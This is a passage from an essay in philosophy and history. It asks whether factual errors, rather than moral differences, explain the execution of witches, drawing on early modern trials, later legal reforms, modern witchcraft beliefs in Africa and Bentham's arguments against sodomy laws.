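However, the exception explains only why suspected witches fared worse than other suspects. Blank (2012), in *Presumption, Torture, and the Controversy over Excepted Crimes, 1600–1632*, explains that even under the ordinary rules, courts could torture a suspected murderer if they had what lawyers called half-full proof, such as the testimony of one witness of impeccable reputation. Beliefs about witches don't account for that. Perhaps the judges held the factual belief that torture usually produced the truth if the interrogator was careful, or perhaps they minded less than we do about hurting a suspect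 who might be innocent.

### How danger lowers the standard of proof

The amount of proof we need depends partly on what happens if we are wrong. *Some Miscellany Observations On our present Debates respecting Witchcrafts* (1692), a dialogue printed during the Salem witch trials, illustrates this. Its title page gives only the initials P. E. and J. A., but historians usually attribute it to the Boston minister Samuel Willard. One speaker defends the trials and the other criticises them, though both believe in witches. The defender says that we believe two men who report seeing lions in Africa at different times, and asks why two witnesses to two different acts of witchcraft should not be enough as well. The critic answers that false reports about lions hurt nobody, whereas a mistaken conviction does irreparable harm.

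A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, extends this thought to the harm done by a mistaken acquittal. Let *p* be the probability that the accused is guilty, *C* the cost of convicting an innocent person, and *B* the cost of acquitting a guilty one. If the court convicts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it acquits, the expected cost is *pB*. A court that wants to keep this cost as low as possible should convict when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pB*, which means when

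*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Then the court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. If the judges come to believe that a witch left at liberty will do ten times as much harm as an ordinary criminal, *B* rises tenfold and equals *C*, so the threshold falls to 0.50. If they think witches are a hundred times as dangerous, it falls to about 0.09, and they should convict even a woman who is very probably innocent. The threshold falls because the judges' estimate of the danger has changed, although they value each life as they did before.

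The writers on witchcraft thought the danger was enormous. Bodin warned that a country which tolerated witches would suffer "pestilences, famines, and wars". Boguet wrote in the dedication of his book that witches were everywhere in their thousands, multiplying like worms. Someone who believed this could care as much as we do about convicting the innocent and still accept evidence that we would throw out.

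The calculation also shows a weakness in Bodin's argument. He complained that witchcraft was hard to prove, but the threshold depends only on *B* and *C*. Poor evidence leaves the probability of guilt low, which is a reason to acquit. Secrecy affects the threshold only if it adds to the danger, for instance because people will take up witchcraft once they see that courts never convict.

Danger can also be a reason for more care. If a witch has killed a child and the court burns somebody else, the real witch is still free. If the court would otherwise have caught her, the harm of convicting the wrong woman is *C* + *B*, and the threshold becomes (*C* + *B*)/(*C* + 2*B*). With witches ten times as dangerous as other criminals, this is 0.67 instead of 0.50, and it stays above one half however dangerous they are. Bodin's advice to acquit almost nobody makes sense only if he thought the supply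 of witches was practically endless, or that wrongful convictions were rare.

### Believers who wanted better trials

Some people who believed in dangerous witches did not accept the exception, so that belief alone was not enough to produce unfair trials. Blank distinguishes three views of what the exception covered. The Italian lawyer Rolando a Valle thought that an exceptional crime could justify a heavier punishment but no change in the trial, because during the trial there is only an accusation of an enormous crime. Tiberio Deciani allowed changes to some minor rules, such as hearing witnesses once instead of three times, but he still required stronger evidence for torture than for opening an investigation. Giuseppe Mascardi accepted torture on slighter evidence than usual.

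Martín Delrío, a Jesuit who wrote an influential treatise on magic, went further. Judges were traditionally supposed to resolve doubtful cases in favour of "the better part", which Delrío took to mean the state rather than the accused. He said that a judge facing two probable opinions could follow the less probable one if it was more useful to the state. He added that torture might benefit the accused too, since a guilty person who confessed might save her soul, while one who died without confessing would go to hell.

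Delrío's reasoning resembles the calculation because he lets the danger to the public lower the standard of proof. Rolando refuses to do this. Someone might object that even an unproved accusation carries some risk, which a prudent court should take into account. If Rolando still insisted on the ordinary rules, he would have to say that the accused is entitled to them however frightening the charge. This is a disagreement about fairness, and better information about witches would not obviously end it.

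Other disagreements among believers were more factual. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who had heard the confessions of many suspects, published his *Cautio Criminalis* against the trials in 1631. In the extracts translated as *The Witch Hunts and Their Critics*, he concedes there are some witches and calls their crime monstrous, but he thinks the courts' methods must have condemned many innocent people to burn. When a storm breaks or an illness resists treatment, he says, people think at once of witchcraft and blame whoever happened to be passing. Bodin had told judges to treat this sort of coincidence as evidence. The two men could value innocent life equally and still disagree about how often a suspicious passer-by is a witch.

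The Salem dialogue mixes both kinds of disagreement. Its defender of the trials asks how courts can detect witches if they do not accept weaker proof. The critic replies that "the more horrid the Crime is, the more Cautious we ought to be", because a conviction brings lasting infamy and also ruins the family. In terms of the calculation, he thinks *C* rises with the gravity of the charge. If *C* and *B* both rise tenfold, the threshold stays at 0.91.

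But each speaker also relies on beliefs about God. When the critic asks how the defender would like to face such an accusation himself, the defender says that God would never permit it, so he expects few wrongful convictions. The critic thinks that God sometimes lets false witnesses kill the innocent. He is also willing to let some witches go, because he believes that some people's sins come to judgment only later. This makes a guilty witch's escape less serious to him, and a modern reader may admire his caution without sharing the belief.

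The critic also explains how a court should try a real witch. The court needs proof that someone did a particular act, that the act could only have been witchcraft, and that the accused did it. As proof of the last point, he accepts a voluntary confession from someone of sound mind, or two witnesses who perceived the same act through their ordinary senses. He rejects the testimony of afflicted people who say that the prisoner's ghostly shape attacked them, since the devil might imitate an innocent person. Except for the reasoning about the devil, little of this would seem strange to a modern lawyer, and supporters could accept these rules while still believing in witches.

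If witches were real, some modern people would probably side with Bodin rather than the critic. Blank points out that lawyers still argue about whether treason and terrorism justify weaker standards of evidence, on the similar grounds that the planning is secret and the danger is great.

### Burning and the crowd

The standard of proof has no bearing on how a convicted witch should die. Belief in witches does not determine the method of execution either, since English and Scottish courts also believed in witches but did not usually burn them alive. To explain burning by factual error, we need a further mistaken belief.

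One possible reason for burning witches is deterrence. Bodin wanted punishment to strike awe into those who saw it, and if a slow public death stopped many people from becoming witches, someone who hated suffering might still order it. Another is purification, the belief that fire rids the community of a source of infection. This could explain why people burned the body, but the Scots strangled witches first, which suggests they did not think purification required a living victim. A third is damnation. If hell is endless, an hour of pain is worth enduring to escape it, as Delrío said of torture. But he was defending torture as a way to get a confession, which is no reason to burn a woman who has already confessed and repented, unless the pain itself does her soul some good.

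In *On the Demon-Mania of Witches*, Bodin says that the greatest benefit of punishing witches is appeasing the wrath of God, and the least is punishing crime for its own sake. This ranking favours the factual explanation, because it makes the penalty a way of preventing famine and plague. But his account of why God is angry also includes a moral principle. He says that even the pettiest prince avenges insults to himself with death, so a ruler who pardons witches insults God. He also says that no penalty is cruel enough for them. A modern reader who became convinced that God would starve the country unless we burned witches might give in out of fear and still think the demand monstrous, whereas Bodin thought it was just.

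Smyth uses a later execution to argue that people's moral thinking has often been much less sensitive to suffering than ours. The philosopher Michel Foucault describes the execution at the beginning of *Discipline and Punish*. In 1757 Robert-François Damiens stabbed Louis XV of France, who recovered. Executioners in Paris tore Damiens's flesh with pincers, poured molten lead and boiling oil into the wounds, and had horses pull him apart. Smyth says there is no other way to interpret people who stand and cheer at such a thing.

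Damiens's case is useful because it lacks most of the factual mistakes that complicate witch trials. The attack happened, he did it, and there was ample proof. The remaining questions are whether anyone deserves such a death and whether a state may inflict it.

Smyth is too quick to rule out other interpretations. Spectators may have believed that only terror would protect the king, and that his murder would lead to civil war. The newspaper report Foucault quotes also describes spectators edified by an old priest's efforts to console Damiens, not a cheering crowd. Still, people did gather to watch executions, and beliefs about deterrence explain why they might tolerate an execution more than they explain why they might enjoy it. Everyone in the square knew how much Damiens was suffering. If some of them were pleased, they either cared less about his pain than we would or thought that he deserved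 it, and both of these are moral differences.

### Punishing witches who have no powers

The belief that witchcraft happens is the one item on the list that Lewis says has changed. Yet two seventeenth-century Englishmen defended the punishment without relying on that belief. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), writes that witchcraft is not "any real power", but that witches are "justly punished" because they believe they can do harm by it and mean to do so if they can. The jurist John Selden made the same argument in his table talk. He said the law against witches did not prove that there were any, but punished the malice of people who used such means to try to kill. His example was a man who claims he can take a life by turning his hat three times and crying "Buzz". The man can do no such thing, but Selden thought a state could justly execute anyone who did this with the intention of killing.

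Hobbes and Selden replace the crime of killing by magic with the crime of trying to kill by magic. The new charge is not absurd, since a modern court could convict a man of attempted murder if he stabbed an empty bed because he thought his enemy was asleep in it. So when a society stops believing in witches' powers, that does not by itself explain why it stops punishing witches, which is a problem for step (3) of Lewis's argument.

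The argument applies only to people who tried to harm someone by magic. It gives no reason to punish a woman who confessed under torture to spells she had never cast, or whose neighbours blamed her for a hailstorm. Anyone who thinks that most of the accused were like this can reject most of the executions on factual grounds, without disputing Hobbes's principle. But people who agree that the hat can't kill anyone may still disagree about how to treat the man with the hat. Some will think that he deserves to die because he is as wicked as a successful murderer. Others will say that he has hurt nobody and needs watching, in case he tries a method that works.

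A Zambian court convicted two men of witchcraft offences without deciding whether magic works. The BBC's *Two men jailed for attempting to bewitch and kill Zambia's president* reports that police found them with charms, including a live chameleon, and that prosecutors alleged a fugitive former MP had hired them to bewitch President Hakainde Hichilema. In September 2025 the magistrate, Fine Mayambu, said that the question was not whether the men had supernatural powers but whether they had claimed to have them. The law was passed in 1914, under colonial rule, and the Associated Press (2025) reports that it defines witchcraft as pretending to exercise supernatural power in order to cause fear. Hobbes's reason for punishing witches would not cover a fraud who doesn't believe in magic, but this law does, since such a person can still frighten people. International IDEA's *Two men sentenced to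 prison for witchcraft plot against president* (2025) notes that the case raised concerns about fair trials and that such prosecutions are rare.

The two men received two years in prison with hard labour. Selden would have allowed the state to execute them if they had meant to kill. Disbelief in magic can't explain why these penalties differ, because neither the magistrate nor Selden needed to believe in it.

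## Witch trials: did executions stop because belief stopped?

In step (3) of his argument, Lewis claims that we do not execute witches because we do not believe in them. If this also explains why Europeans stopped executing witches, then judges, or the people who controlled them, must have stopped believing in witches first. The evidence mostly suggests that the executions stopped first. Many of the first judges who refused to convict accused witches still believed that witches existed. But to convict, a judge also needs to believe that he can tell a witch from an innocent woman, and many of these judges no longer believed they could.

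### The number of trials, and when they ended

Brian Levack, a historian of witch-hunting, estimates in 15 Minute History's *Witch Hunting in Early Modern Europe* that European courts tried about 100,000 people for witchcraft between roughly 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. About 80 per cent of the accused were women. Lemieux, in *Witch-Hunting in Early Modern Europe*, also puts the deaths at around 50,000. Johnson and Koyama cite a count by William Monter of around 25,000 deaths in Switzerland and the Holy Roman Empire, which included the German lands. Monter thought this was three-quarters of all executions, which implies a total of about 33,000, so the estimates are rough. Historians agree that the hunts were worst in the German lands. Levack says 274 people died in the territory of the Prince Bishop of Eichstätt in 1629 alone, and a hunt in 1585 left two German villages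 with only one woman each.

The trials ended at different times in different places. In Spain they largely stopped after 1611. In France, the Parlement of Paris, the highest court, was overturning most death sentences for witchcraft before 1600, and Louis XIV banned such prosecutions throughout the kingdom in the early 1680s. In the Austrian lands, Maria Theresa issued a law in 1766 that did not deny that witchcraft existed but made it almost impossible to prosecute anyone for it. The law forbade courts to prick suspects, throw them into cold water or search them for the devil's mark.

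The last people known for certain to have been executed for witchcraft in England were three women from Bideford in Devon, hanged in 1682. Callow (2021), in *Recovering the Bideford Witches*, calls them the last group of women to die for witchcraft in England. Historians long believed that another Devon woman, Alice Molland, was executed in 1685, but *In search of Alice Molland* (Stoyle, 2024) re-examines her case. According to The Independent, Stoyle thinks a court official misspelled the name of Avis Molland, who lived for several more years. Parliament did not repeal the witchcraft law until 1736.

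Belief faded more slowly than executions did. Ian Bostridge writes in *Witchcraft repealed* (1996) that educated people in England still widely believed in witchcraft around 1670, and that "confident jeering scepticism" triumphed only some time in the eighteenth century. In 1768 John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, complained that most learned men in Europe had come to dismiss witches as old wives' fables. Yet in 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that to deny "the possibility, nay, actual existence, of witchcraft" was to contradict the word of God. According to Johnson and Koyama, belief in witchcraft lasted well into the nineteenth century in the French countryside.

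England hanged its last convicted witches while many educated people still believed in witchcraft, and disbelief became normal among them only after the hangings had stopped. We cannot tell from these dates what any particular judge thought, since a judge with private doubts in 1680 might have kept them to himself. Bostridge warns against confusing the history of prosecutions with the history of belief, or belief with what people wrote. To find out why courts stopped convicting, we need to examine the reasons judges gave and the rules they changed.

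### Levack's explanation

Levack credits the decline of the trials mainly to lawyers. He says they came to realise that courts had executed innocent people on flimsy evidence or forced them to confess under torture. Most of these lawyers still thought witchcraft was possible, but they concluded that nobody could prove it in court. Levack also discusses the general causes of the decline in an essay for a 1999 volume by Ankarloo, Clark and colleagues. He starts with judicial scepticism and procedural caution, then turns to changes in beliefs about witches, in religion, and in society and the economy.

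The way a large hunt grew helps explain why rules of proof could matter so much. Villagers usually began by accusing a neighbour of harming them by magic. Judges who had read treatises on witchcraft then asked about the devil and the sabbath, a secret gathering where witches were supposed to worship him. They tortured the suspect until she confessed, and again until she named the others she had seen there. The court arrested those people and did the same to them. A court could stop a hunt from growing this way by refusing to torture suspects or to act on the names they gave, even if every judge on it believed in the sabbath.

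A comparison of England and Scotland supports Levack's view. People in both countries believed in witches, but Scotland executed about three times as many as England. Johnson and Koyama, drawing on Levack's work, explain that Scottish law also restricted torture, which required a warrant from the privy council, but local lords and judges often tortured suspects without one. The English government was better able to enforce its rules, except during the civil war of the 1640s, when central authority broke down. In those years the witch-finder Matthew Hopkins kept suspects awake for up to 72 hours and secured more than 150 convictions and executions, by Levack's count.

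Someone could believe in witches and still oppose the trials, as Blackstone did. He insisted that witchcraft was real, but agreed with the essayist Joseph Addison that nobody should believe any particular modern case of it. A judge with this attitude would acquit everyone accused of witchcraft.

### Salazar and the Basque witches

The best-known case of a believer ending a witch-hunt comes from Navarre, in northern Spain. The hunt began when María de Ximildegui, a young woman who had been working in France, came home to the village of Zugarramurdi in December 1608. She said she had belonged to a coven in France and had also attended the devil's gatherings in Zugarramurdi, and she named neighbours she claimed to have seen there. Within four weeks, at least ten people confessed in the parish church and begged their neighbours' pardon.

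The Spanish Inquisition prosecuted heresy, which included devil worship by Christians. By February 1609 its tribunal at Logroño had imprisoned four supposed ringleaders and six other villagers who had tried to take back their confessions. The inquisitors refused to believe the retractions. In November 1610 they sentenced thirty-one people at a public ceremony. Twenty who had confessed and repented received penances of imprisonment and exile. The other eleven had refused to confess, and the tribunal condemned them to the stake. Five of them had already died in prison, so the executioners burned effigies in their place.

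Accusations kept spreading. Hundreds of children said that witches were taking them to the devil's gatherings against their will. The governing council of the Inquisition in Madrid ordered another tour of the district. Alonso de Salazar Frías, the most junior of the three inquisitors at Logroño, made the tour from May 1611 to January 1612 and settled 1,802 cases. In 1,384 of them he absolved a child as a precaution. He reconciled another 290 people to the Church for witchcraft, and heard 81 people withdraw their confessions. He also learned that local people had used bribery, threats and torture to produce confessions.

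In March 1612 Salazar reported to Madrid that the tribunal did not have enough proof to try any suspect, present or future. The witches' statements contradicted one another, and there was almost no physical evidence of devil-worship or harmful magic. His two colleagues were outraged, and the three men argued for a year and a half. In 1614 the council called Salazar to Madrid and, with his help, issued new instructions to every tribunal in Spanish territory. Inquisitors now had to distinguish real events from illusions, consider other explanations for disasters, discourage forced confessions, and let people withdraw confessions made under oath. The council also lifted the sentences of 1610, even for the dead, so that their descendants would not live in disgrace.

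In *Village Infernos and Witches’ Advocates*, Lu Ann Homza concludes that Salazar doubted whether his tribunal had enough proof, but did not doubt that witchcraft was possible in theory. He changed his mind partly because people gave him moving accounts of what they had suffered. Her book corrects earlier historians, who admired him as a rational man ahead of his time who overturned a superstition. The older work, above all by Gustav Henningsen, relied on the Inquisition's own papers. Homza also read the records of the royal and bishop's courts in Pamplona, and found that accused witches had sued the people who slandered and attacked them, winning several cases while the inquisitors were still struggling to control the hunt. Officials of all three court systems worked together to end it.

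Her account also makes the 1614 instructions look less like a discovery. For full proof, the courts of Navarre already required a confession or two eyewitnesses to the same event, and a suspect who confessed under torture had to confirm the confession afterwards. The inquisitors at Logroño had neglected standards they knew well, and the tribunal's notaries, who wrote down the testimony, were out of control. So Salazar mainly brought back to Madrid information about how these particular confessions had come about. The principle that a court should not rely on such confessions was already familiar.

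### Taxes and trials in France

Johnson and Koyama propose a different reason for the decline, one that does not require any judge to change his mind. They argue that witch trials in France became less common as the central government gained control of local courts. The king's ministers wanted to collect more tax, and they needed courts that followed standard procedures to do so. Local judges who had to follow the ordinary rules of evidence could convict very few people of witchcraft.

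They set out part of this reasoning in a small mathematical model of two regions. Let θ be the fear of witches that comes from causes such as bad weather and ideology. Each court chooses how far to depart from the legal rules, *s*. A court that departs too little disappoints people who are demanding trials. One that departs further has to bear more expense and disorder, and γ measures how much this matters. A departure in one region also raises fear in the other, because people take a trial as confirmation that witches are real. The strength of this effect is β, which lies between 0 and 1. If each local court considers only its own region, both choose

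*s* = θ/(1 + γ − β).

A central court that considers both regions chooses

*s* = (1 − β)θ/((1 − β)² + γ),

which is lower. For illustration, suppose that θ and γ are both 1 and β is 0.5. The local courts choose 0.67, while the central court chooses 0.40. The original fear θ is the same in both cases, so courts can become stricter although nothing has happened to weaken belief. Total fear in each region, θ + β*s*, then falls from 1.33 to 1.20, because fewer improper trials are feeding it. Here the loss of belief is an effect of the change in the courts, which reverses the order in Lewis's step (3).

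To test the argument, Johnson and Koyama collected records of over 2,000 trials between 1550 and 1700. They divided France into 21 regions and the years into three periods, and measured the government's strength by its revenue per head from the *taille*, the main direct tax. Twelve regions held witch trials before 1610, seven between 1610 and 1649, and three after that. Johnson and Koyama then compared each region with itself over time, adjusting for changes in the size of its towns and for changes common to the whole country. When tax per head rose by about one standard deviation, to roughly 2.7 times its earlier level, the expected number of trials fell by about half.

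This effect is large, but a decline in belief may also have reduced the number of trials. After allowing for taxes, the number of trials in 1650–99 was still only 23 per cent of its level before 1610. Whatever caused this fall affected all the regions, and growing disbelief among judges is an obvious candidate. Johnson and Koyama acknowledge that they cannot separate disbelief from other causes that all the regions shared. If beliefs changed faster in regions where royal officials were more active, new ideas could also explain some of the effect that they attribute to taxes.

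The data have problems too. Nearly nine in ten of the trials come from three regions, Metz-Alsace, Gascony and Montpellier. The result is similar without Metz-Alsace, which had the most trials, but the remaining evidence is still very uneven. Regional tax records for most of the sixteenth century do not survive, so the paper uses figures from 1600–09 instead, or estimates the missing ones from a single year.

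The records of individual courts support the explanation. Before 1600 the Parlement of Paris upheld 74 of the 249 death sentences for witchcraft that reached it, or about 30 per cent. Between 1611 and 1640 it upheld under 5 per cent. It banned trial by water in 1588 and spent decades fighting for the right to review witchcraft cases. Meanwhile, courts in the Jura region, in the east, were executing almost half the people they accused.

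In 1670 an apprentice weaver named Bacqué toured about thirty villages in south-west France with two members of the regional court. He stood in each square as the villagers filed past and told the officials which villagers were witches. He named 6,210. The officials had begun proceedings when Henri Pussort, the uncle of Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert, intervened. Some nobles at Versailles responded by having Pussort investigated. Colbert moved Bacqué to the Bastille and cancelled the prosecutions. According to the royal edict, such an irregular procedure would "trouble the repose of families and violate the rules of justice".

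Colbert could have believed in witches and still made the edict's complaint. He needed only to doubt that a weaver could recognise them by sight. Johnson and Koyama also quote the head of the Paris police, the comte d'Argenson, who wanted to lock up sorcerers quietly because public trials caused scandal. They take this as evidence that officials cared about order and were not especially sceptical of the supernatural. But d'Argenson was writing about "false soothsayers, fake witches", so he evidently had some doubts about the people he was dealing with.

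### Why judges stopped trusting the witnesses

Machielsen (2021), in *Bad Reasons*, agrees that doubts about whether the accused was really a witch did more to end the trials than attacks on belief in spirits. A pious Christian could not attend a sabbath to see what happened there, and a death by magic left no murder weapon, so judges and scholars depended on what other people told them. Much of it came from old, poor, uneducated women. Machielsen argues that these doubts arose as educated men increasingly refused to take the word of such people. These men came to see belief in witches as vulgar and disbelief as a mark of their own class.

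His evidence includes *The Discoverie of Witchcraft* (1584), by the sceptic Reginald Scot. Scot described supposed witches as old, lame, wrinkled and superstitious, and mocked the idea that the devil would need a toothless old woman to carry out his plans. The book had little success at first. A 1665 reprint recommended it to judges and jurors before they sentenced "Poor, Miserable and Ignorant People". By 1718 an ambitious clergyman, Francis Hutchinson, could attack witchcraft beliefs in print, with a biblical motto about old wives' fables.

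The sceptics' arguments had hardly improved. The Victorian historian William Lecky remarked that no new argument was strong enough to account for the change. The historian Michael Hunter says that Enlightenment thinkers rejected magic for bad reasons. A review of his book *The Decline of Magic* in Reviews in History notes that the sceptics' arguments were unoriginal. People had accused Elizabeth Barton, a visionary known as the Holy Maid of Kent, of fraud before the Reformation in Britain had properly begun.

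Machielsen admits that the direction of cause and effect is unclear, since men might have despised witch beliefs because they had already rejected them. But if he is even partly right, that weakens step (5) of Lewis's argument, where Lewis says that the change was an advance in knowledge. A judge who dismisses a story about broomsticks because the speaker is old and poor has a more accurate belief than he had before, but it rests on prejudice. He would dismiss her just as quickly if she said that her landlord had beaten her.

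### Two different doubts

A judge might doubt that witches exist, or he might believe in them and doubt that courts can identify them. Both are doubts about the facts. Lewis's explanation relies on the first, and the history fits the second better. We could therefore replace step (3) with a narrower claim:

(3a) Courts stopped executing witches largely because judges stopped believing that they could tell witches from innocent people.

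Salazar and the lawyers Levack describes are both evidence for (3a). (3a) also preserves much of Lewis's point, because a judge can lose confidence in the evidence without changing his mind about what witches deserve. English law still prescribed death for witchcraft for more than fifty years after the Bideford hangings. This is weak evidence that the old principle survived, since legislatures often leave old laws alone, but it is what we would expect if the doubts were about proof.

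However, (3a) cannot explain every acquittal. A judge who learns that neighbours tortured the suspect will think her less likely to be guilty, even if his values stay the same. Another judge might acquit because of a moral change, if he comes to think it much worse to burn an innocent woman and so demands stronger proof. Salazar's report is mostly about contradictions and missing evidence, so it fits the factual explanation. But he had also spent eight months listening to people who had suffered, and we can't tell whether he cared about them more at the end.

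Some executions stopped without any judge changing his mind. The officials who toured the villages with Bacqué presumably still believed in witches, and in his ability to pick them out, when Colbert overruled them, but they could no longer act on these beliefs. In this respect the end of the trials resembles the king who stops breaking criminals on the wheel because he cannot pay the executioner. The comparison is imperfect because Colbert appealed to the rules of justice as well as to public order.

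The second doubt also changes the comparison with mousetraps. Suppose a man believes he has mice but puts away his traps because they keep catching songbirds. He cares about songbirds but has become no kinder to mice. Someone who didn't care about songbirds could have learned the same thing and left the traps out. Salazar's colleagues read his report and still thought his tour had failed. They might have cared less about the innocent than he did, or they might have disbelieved him, since they also thought the courts in Pamplona were doing the devil's work. In either case, knowledge about the trials could save people only if somebody already thought innocent suspects mattered.

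### People who believe in witches today

Some people still believe in witches, so Lewis's present-tense "we" does not include everyone. *Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (Gershman, 2022) combined surveys of more than 140,000 people in 95 countries and territories, carried out between 2008 and 2017. Over 40 per cent said they believed in the evil eye (the idea that an envious look can do supernatural harm) or that certain people could cast curses or spells that cause bad things to happen to someone. The figure ranged from 9 per cent in Sweden to 90 per cent in Tunisia. The surveys did not cover India or China, and because the question combined witchcraft with the evil eye, the figures do not measure belief in witchcraft alone.

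More recent figures are similar. *Spells, curses and ways to see the future* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) covers 35 countries where interviewers asked adults whether spells, curses or other magic can influence people's lives. In Ghana, 87 per cent said yes, compared with 30 per cent in the United States and about a fifth in Sweden. The Swedish figure is about twice Gershman's, perhaps because this question does not mention harm. In Germany, 49 per cent of adults who pray every day believe in the power of spells or curses, compared with 24 per cent of those who pray less often.

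These surveys did not ask whether anyone should kill witches. Still, there is no sign that three in ten Americans want courts to hang people for casting spells, so disbelief cannot be the only reason Americans do not hang witches. This is a problem for step (3), but perhaps not for step (2), the claim that people who believed what the executioners believed would think witches deserved death. Modern believers may imagine something much milder. Levack says the old judges feared a vast conspiracy whose members ate children and wanted to destroy Christian civilisation. A person who thinks a jealous cousin's curse made her lose her job has no comparable reason to want anyone dead. Other believers may think witches are dangerous but leave their punishment to God, or may oppose the death penalty for everyone. To test step (2) properly, researchers would have to ask people what they think witches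 do and what a court should do about it.

Malawi comes closer to the situation Lewis imagined. An Afrobarometer survey found that 74 per cent of Malawians believe "a lot" in witchcraft, and 72 per cent want it to be a crime. Belief was more common among educated Malawians (82 per cent) than among those with no formal schooling (71 per cent). Gershman found the opposite pattern in his data as a whole, although the difference was small.

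Malawi's current witchcraft law dates from 1911, when the country was under British rule, and assumes that witchcraft does not exist. Africanews' *Malawi scrambles to stop spate of witchcraft mob attacks* (2022) explains that it is a crime to accuse someone of being a witch. In December 2021 a special law commission recommended that the country recognise witchcraft and punish people who practise it. According to the Mail & Guardian, the proposed penalties are up to ten years in prison for practising witchcraft and death for killing someone by it. This is roughly what Lewis would predict, because the heaviest penalty is for killing, and a sceptic who believed that magic could kill might agree that killing by magic is as bad as killing with a knife.

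The commission's chairman, the retired judge Robert Chinangwa, also made the practical argument that laws cannot suppress people's beliefs, and that mobs take over when the law refuses to recognise witchcraft. Such violence continues. FairPlanet's *The women they called witches in Malawi* reports the deaths of two men aged 78 and a woman aged 71, whom a self-proclaimed witch hunter had allegedly forced to swallow poison during a ritual, with the help of local leaders. Skeptic's *Witch-Hunting* says that the authorities rarely enforce the law against accusations. SDDirect's *Witchcraft Accusations* (2022) warns that there is little reliable data on accusations, so nobody knows the full extent of the problem in Africa.

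Even where nearly everyone believes in witches, most suspects are not killed. In northern Ghana, about 1,000 women live in camps after their families and communities drove them out as witches. In July 2020 a mob lynched 90-year-old Akua Denteh in a public market there. Thomas reports that her killing shocked the nation and led to calls to change the law. Most of the people it shocked presumably believed in witchcraft. They may have thought that Denteh was innocent, or that no one should die that way, whatever they had done.

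The number of killings can also change while belief stays much the same. The economist Edward Miguel studied murders in a rural district of Tanzania, where most victims of witch killings were elderly women, usually killed by relatives. About twice as many of these killings happened in years of drought or flood as in other years, while other murders did not increase. The bad weather may have convinced people that a witch was at work, which would be a factual mistake of the kind that interested Lewis. A hungry family may also, or instead, have wanted one less person to feed and used an accusation of witchcraft as an excuse.

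Human rights organisations in Malawi have objected to the commission's plan partly on grounds familiar to Levack's lawyers. Global Issues' *Belief in Witchcraft Costing Lives of Elderly Women in Malawi* (2023) reports their argument that a witch is by definition someone who uses supernatural powers secretly, so a court would have great difficulty with the evidence. A Malawian who is sure that witches exist could accept this argument, and so have a reason to oppose creating the new crime without changing his mind about witchcraft.

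## Laws against homosexuality: what remained when the factual claims fell

Lewis could explain the end of witch executions by saying that there are no witches, but nobody can explain the repeal of laws against homosexuality that way, because men did have sex with men. Many of those whom the courts punished had done what the prosecution described. According to Lafitte's *Homosexuality and the Law* (1958), courts in England and Wales convicted 480 men of private acts with other consenting adults in the three years to March 1956, and 449 of them had made written admissions. Some of these admissions may have been false, since the police had a strong incentive to extract confessions.

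If a factual error explains the verdict, it must therefore lie somewhere else. People may have been wrong about the consequences of the acts, why some men want them, or what kind of condition homosexuality is. Defenders of punishment have made all these kinds of claims since late antiquity, and most were false or unsupported. It is harder to tell whether the verdict ever depended on these claims.

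### Ruined cities, weak men and empty countries

The Roman emperor Justinian, who ruled from 527 to 565, thought that sex between men endangered everyone. Fordham's *Justinian I* gives translations of two of his laws. In Novel 77, from 538, he warned that because of such conduct "cities perish with all their inhabitants". In Novel 141, he pointed to the burning of Sodom and feared that if he ignored the offence, God might "bring ruin upon all". Fordham dates this law to 544, but *Novella 141 of Justinian on Homosexuality* gives 559. The best-known line, about famines, earthquakes and pestilences, follows a passage on blasphemous oaths, and it is unclear whether he also meant it to cover sex.

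Justinian believed that God destroyed cities because of homosexual acts, and a ruler who believed this could want to stop the acts simply to save lives. But Justinian thought God punished the acts because they were wicked, so he could have stopped believing that God sent earthquakes and still condemned them. He also said that not even "brute beasts" did such things. Zoologists have since recorded same-sex behaviour in hundreds of species, but it is hard to imagine this evidence changing his mind. An earlier imperial law, from 390, had already prescribed public burning for men who took a woman's part in sex, and its surviving text does not mention any danger to the city.

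In England, sodomy was an offence only in Church courts until 1533, when Henry VIII's Parliament made it punishable by death. Lafitte found no sign that a scandal or concern for public morals prompted the Act. Henry had just broken with Rome, and Lafitte suspects the King wanted to show that he could now police sins himself. If so, the government needed neither a false belief about sodomy nor a strong moral conviction to pass the law. Parliament kept the death penalty until 1861. In 1885 it extended the law to any "gross indecency" between men, in public or private.

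Jeremy Bentham (1978) tested the usual reasons for punishing sodomy one at a time in *Offences Against One's Self*. As a utilitarian, he thought a punishment needed to prevent more suffering than it caused. He wrote the essay around 1785, when England still hanged men for sodomy, and it went unpublished for almost two centuries. He began by noting that when both partners are willing, the act gives them pleasure and gives nobody else anything to fear. Any reason for punishing it would therefore have to come from a less direct harm.

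The French philosopher Montesquieu had said that sodomy weakened men. Bentham replied that a single act could hardly do so, and that even a habit would justify punishment only if it weakened men more than sex with women, which the law left alone. He knew of no physiological reason to think it did. The Greeks and Romans had practised sodomy openly, and people commonly thought them stronger and braver than any modern nation. The Theban band, one of the most admired units in Greek warfare, was known as a band of lovers.

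Voltaire worried that sex between men would end the human race if it became general. Bentham answered that men could take it up without giving up women. Because pregnancy lasts so long, he reckoned, much less than a hundredth of men's sexual capacity is enough to produce all the children that women can bear. The population would suffer only if men's desire for women was considerably less than a hundredth as strong as their desire for one another. He also noted that ancient Greece had so many people that it kept sending them abroad. Bentham added that anyone who would burn sodomites for the sake of population should think that "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire", since celibacy would end the human race if everyone practised it.

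Bentham's remark about monks is a counterfactual test of whether the verdict stays the same when different conduct causes the same supposed harm. The verdict changes, since Catholic countries honoured monks, who also had no children. Those countries therefore did not burn sodomites simply because they wanted more children.

Bentham gave more weight to the claim that the practice would deprive women of husbands. He concluded that it would not do so on any large scale, because men would still want children, family alliances and a companion for life, and because Greek and Roman men had gone on marrying. Much of his ancient evidence concerns men's relations with adolescent boys. That evidence is relevant to claims about weakness and population, but later reformers defended a different practice, and the evidence would not reassure anyone concerned about consent.

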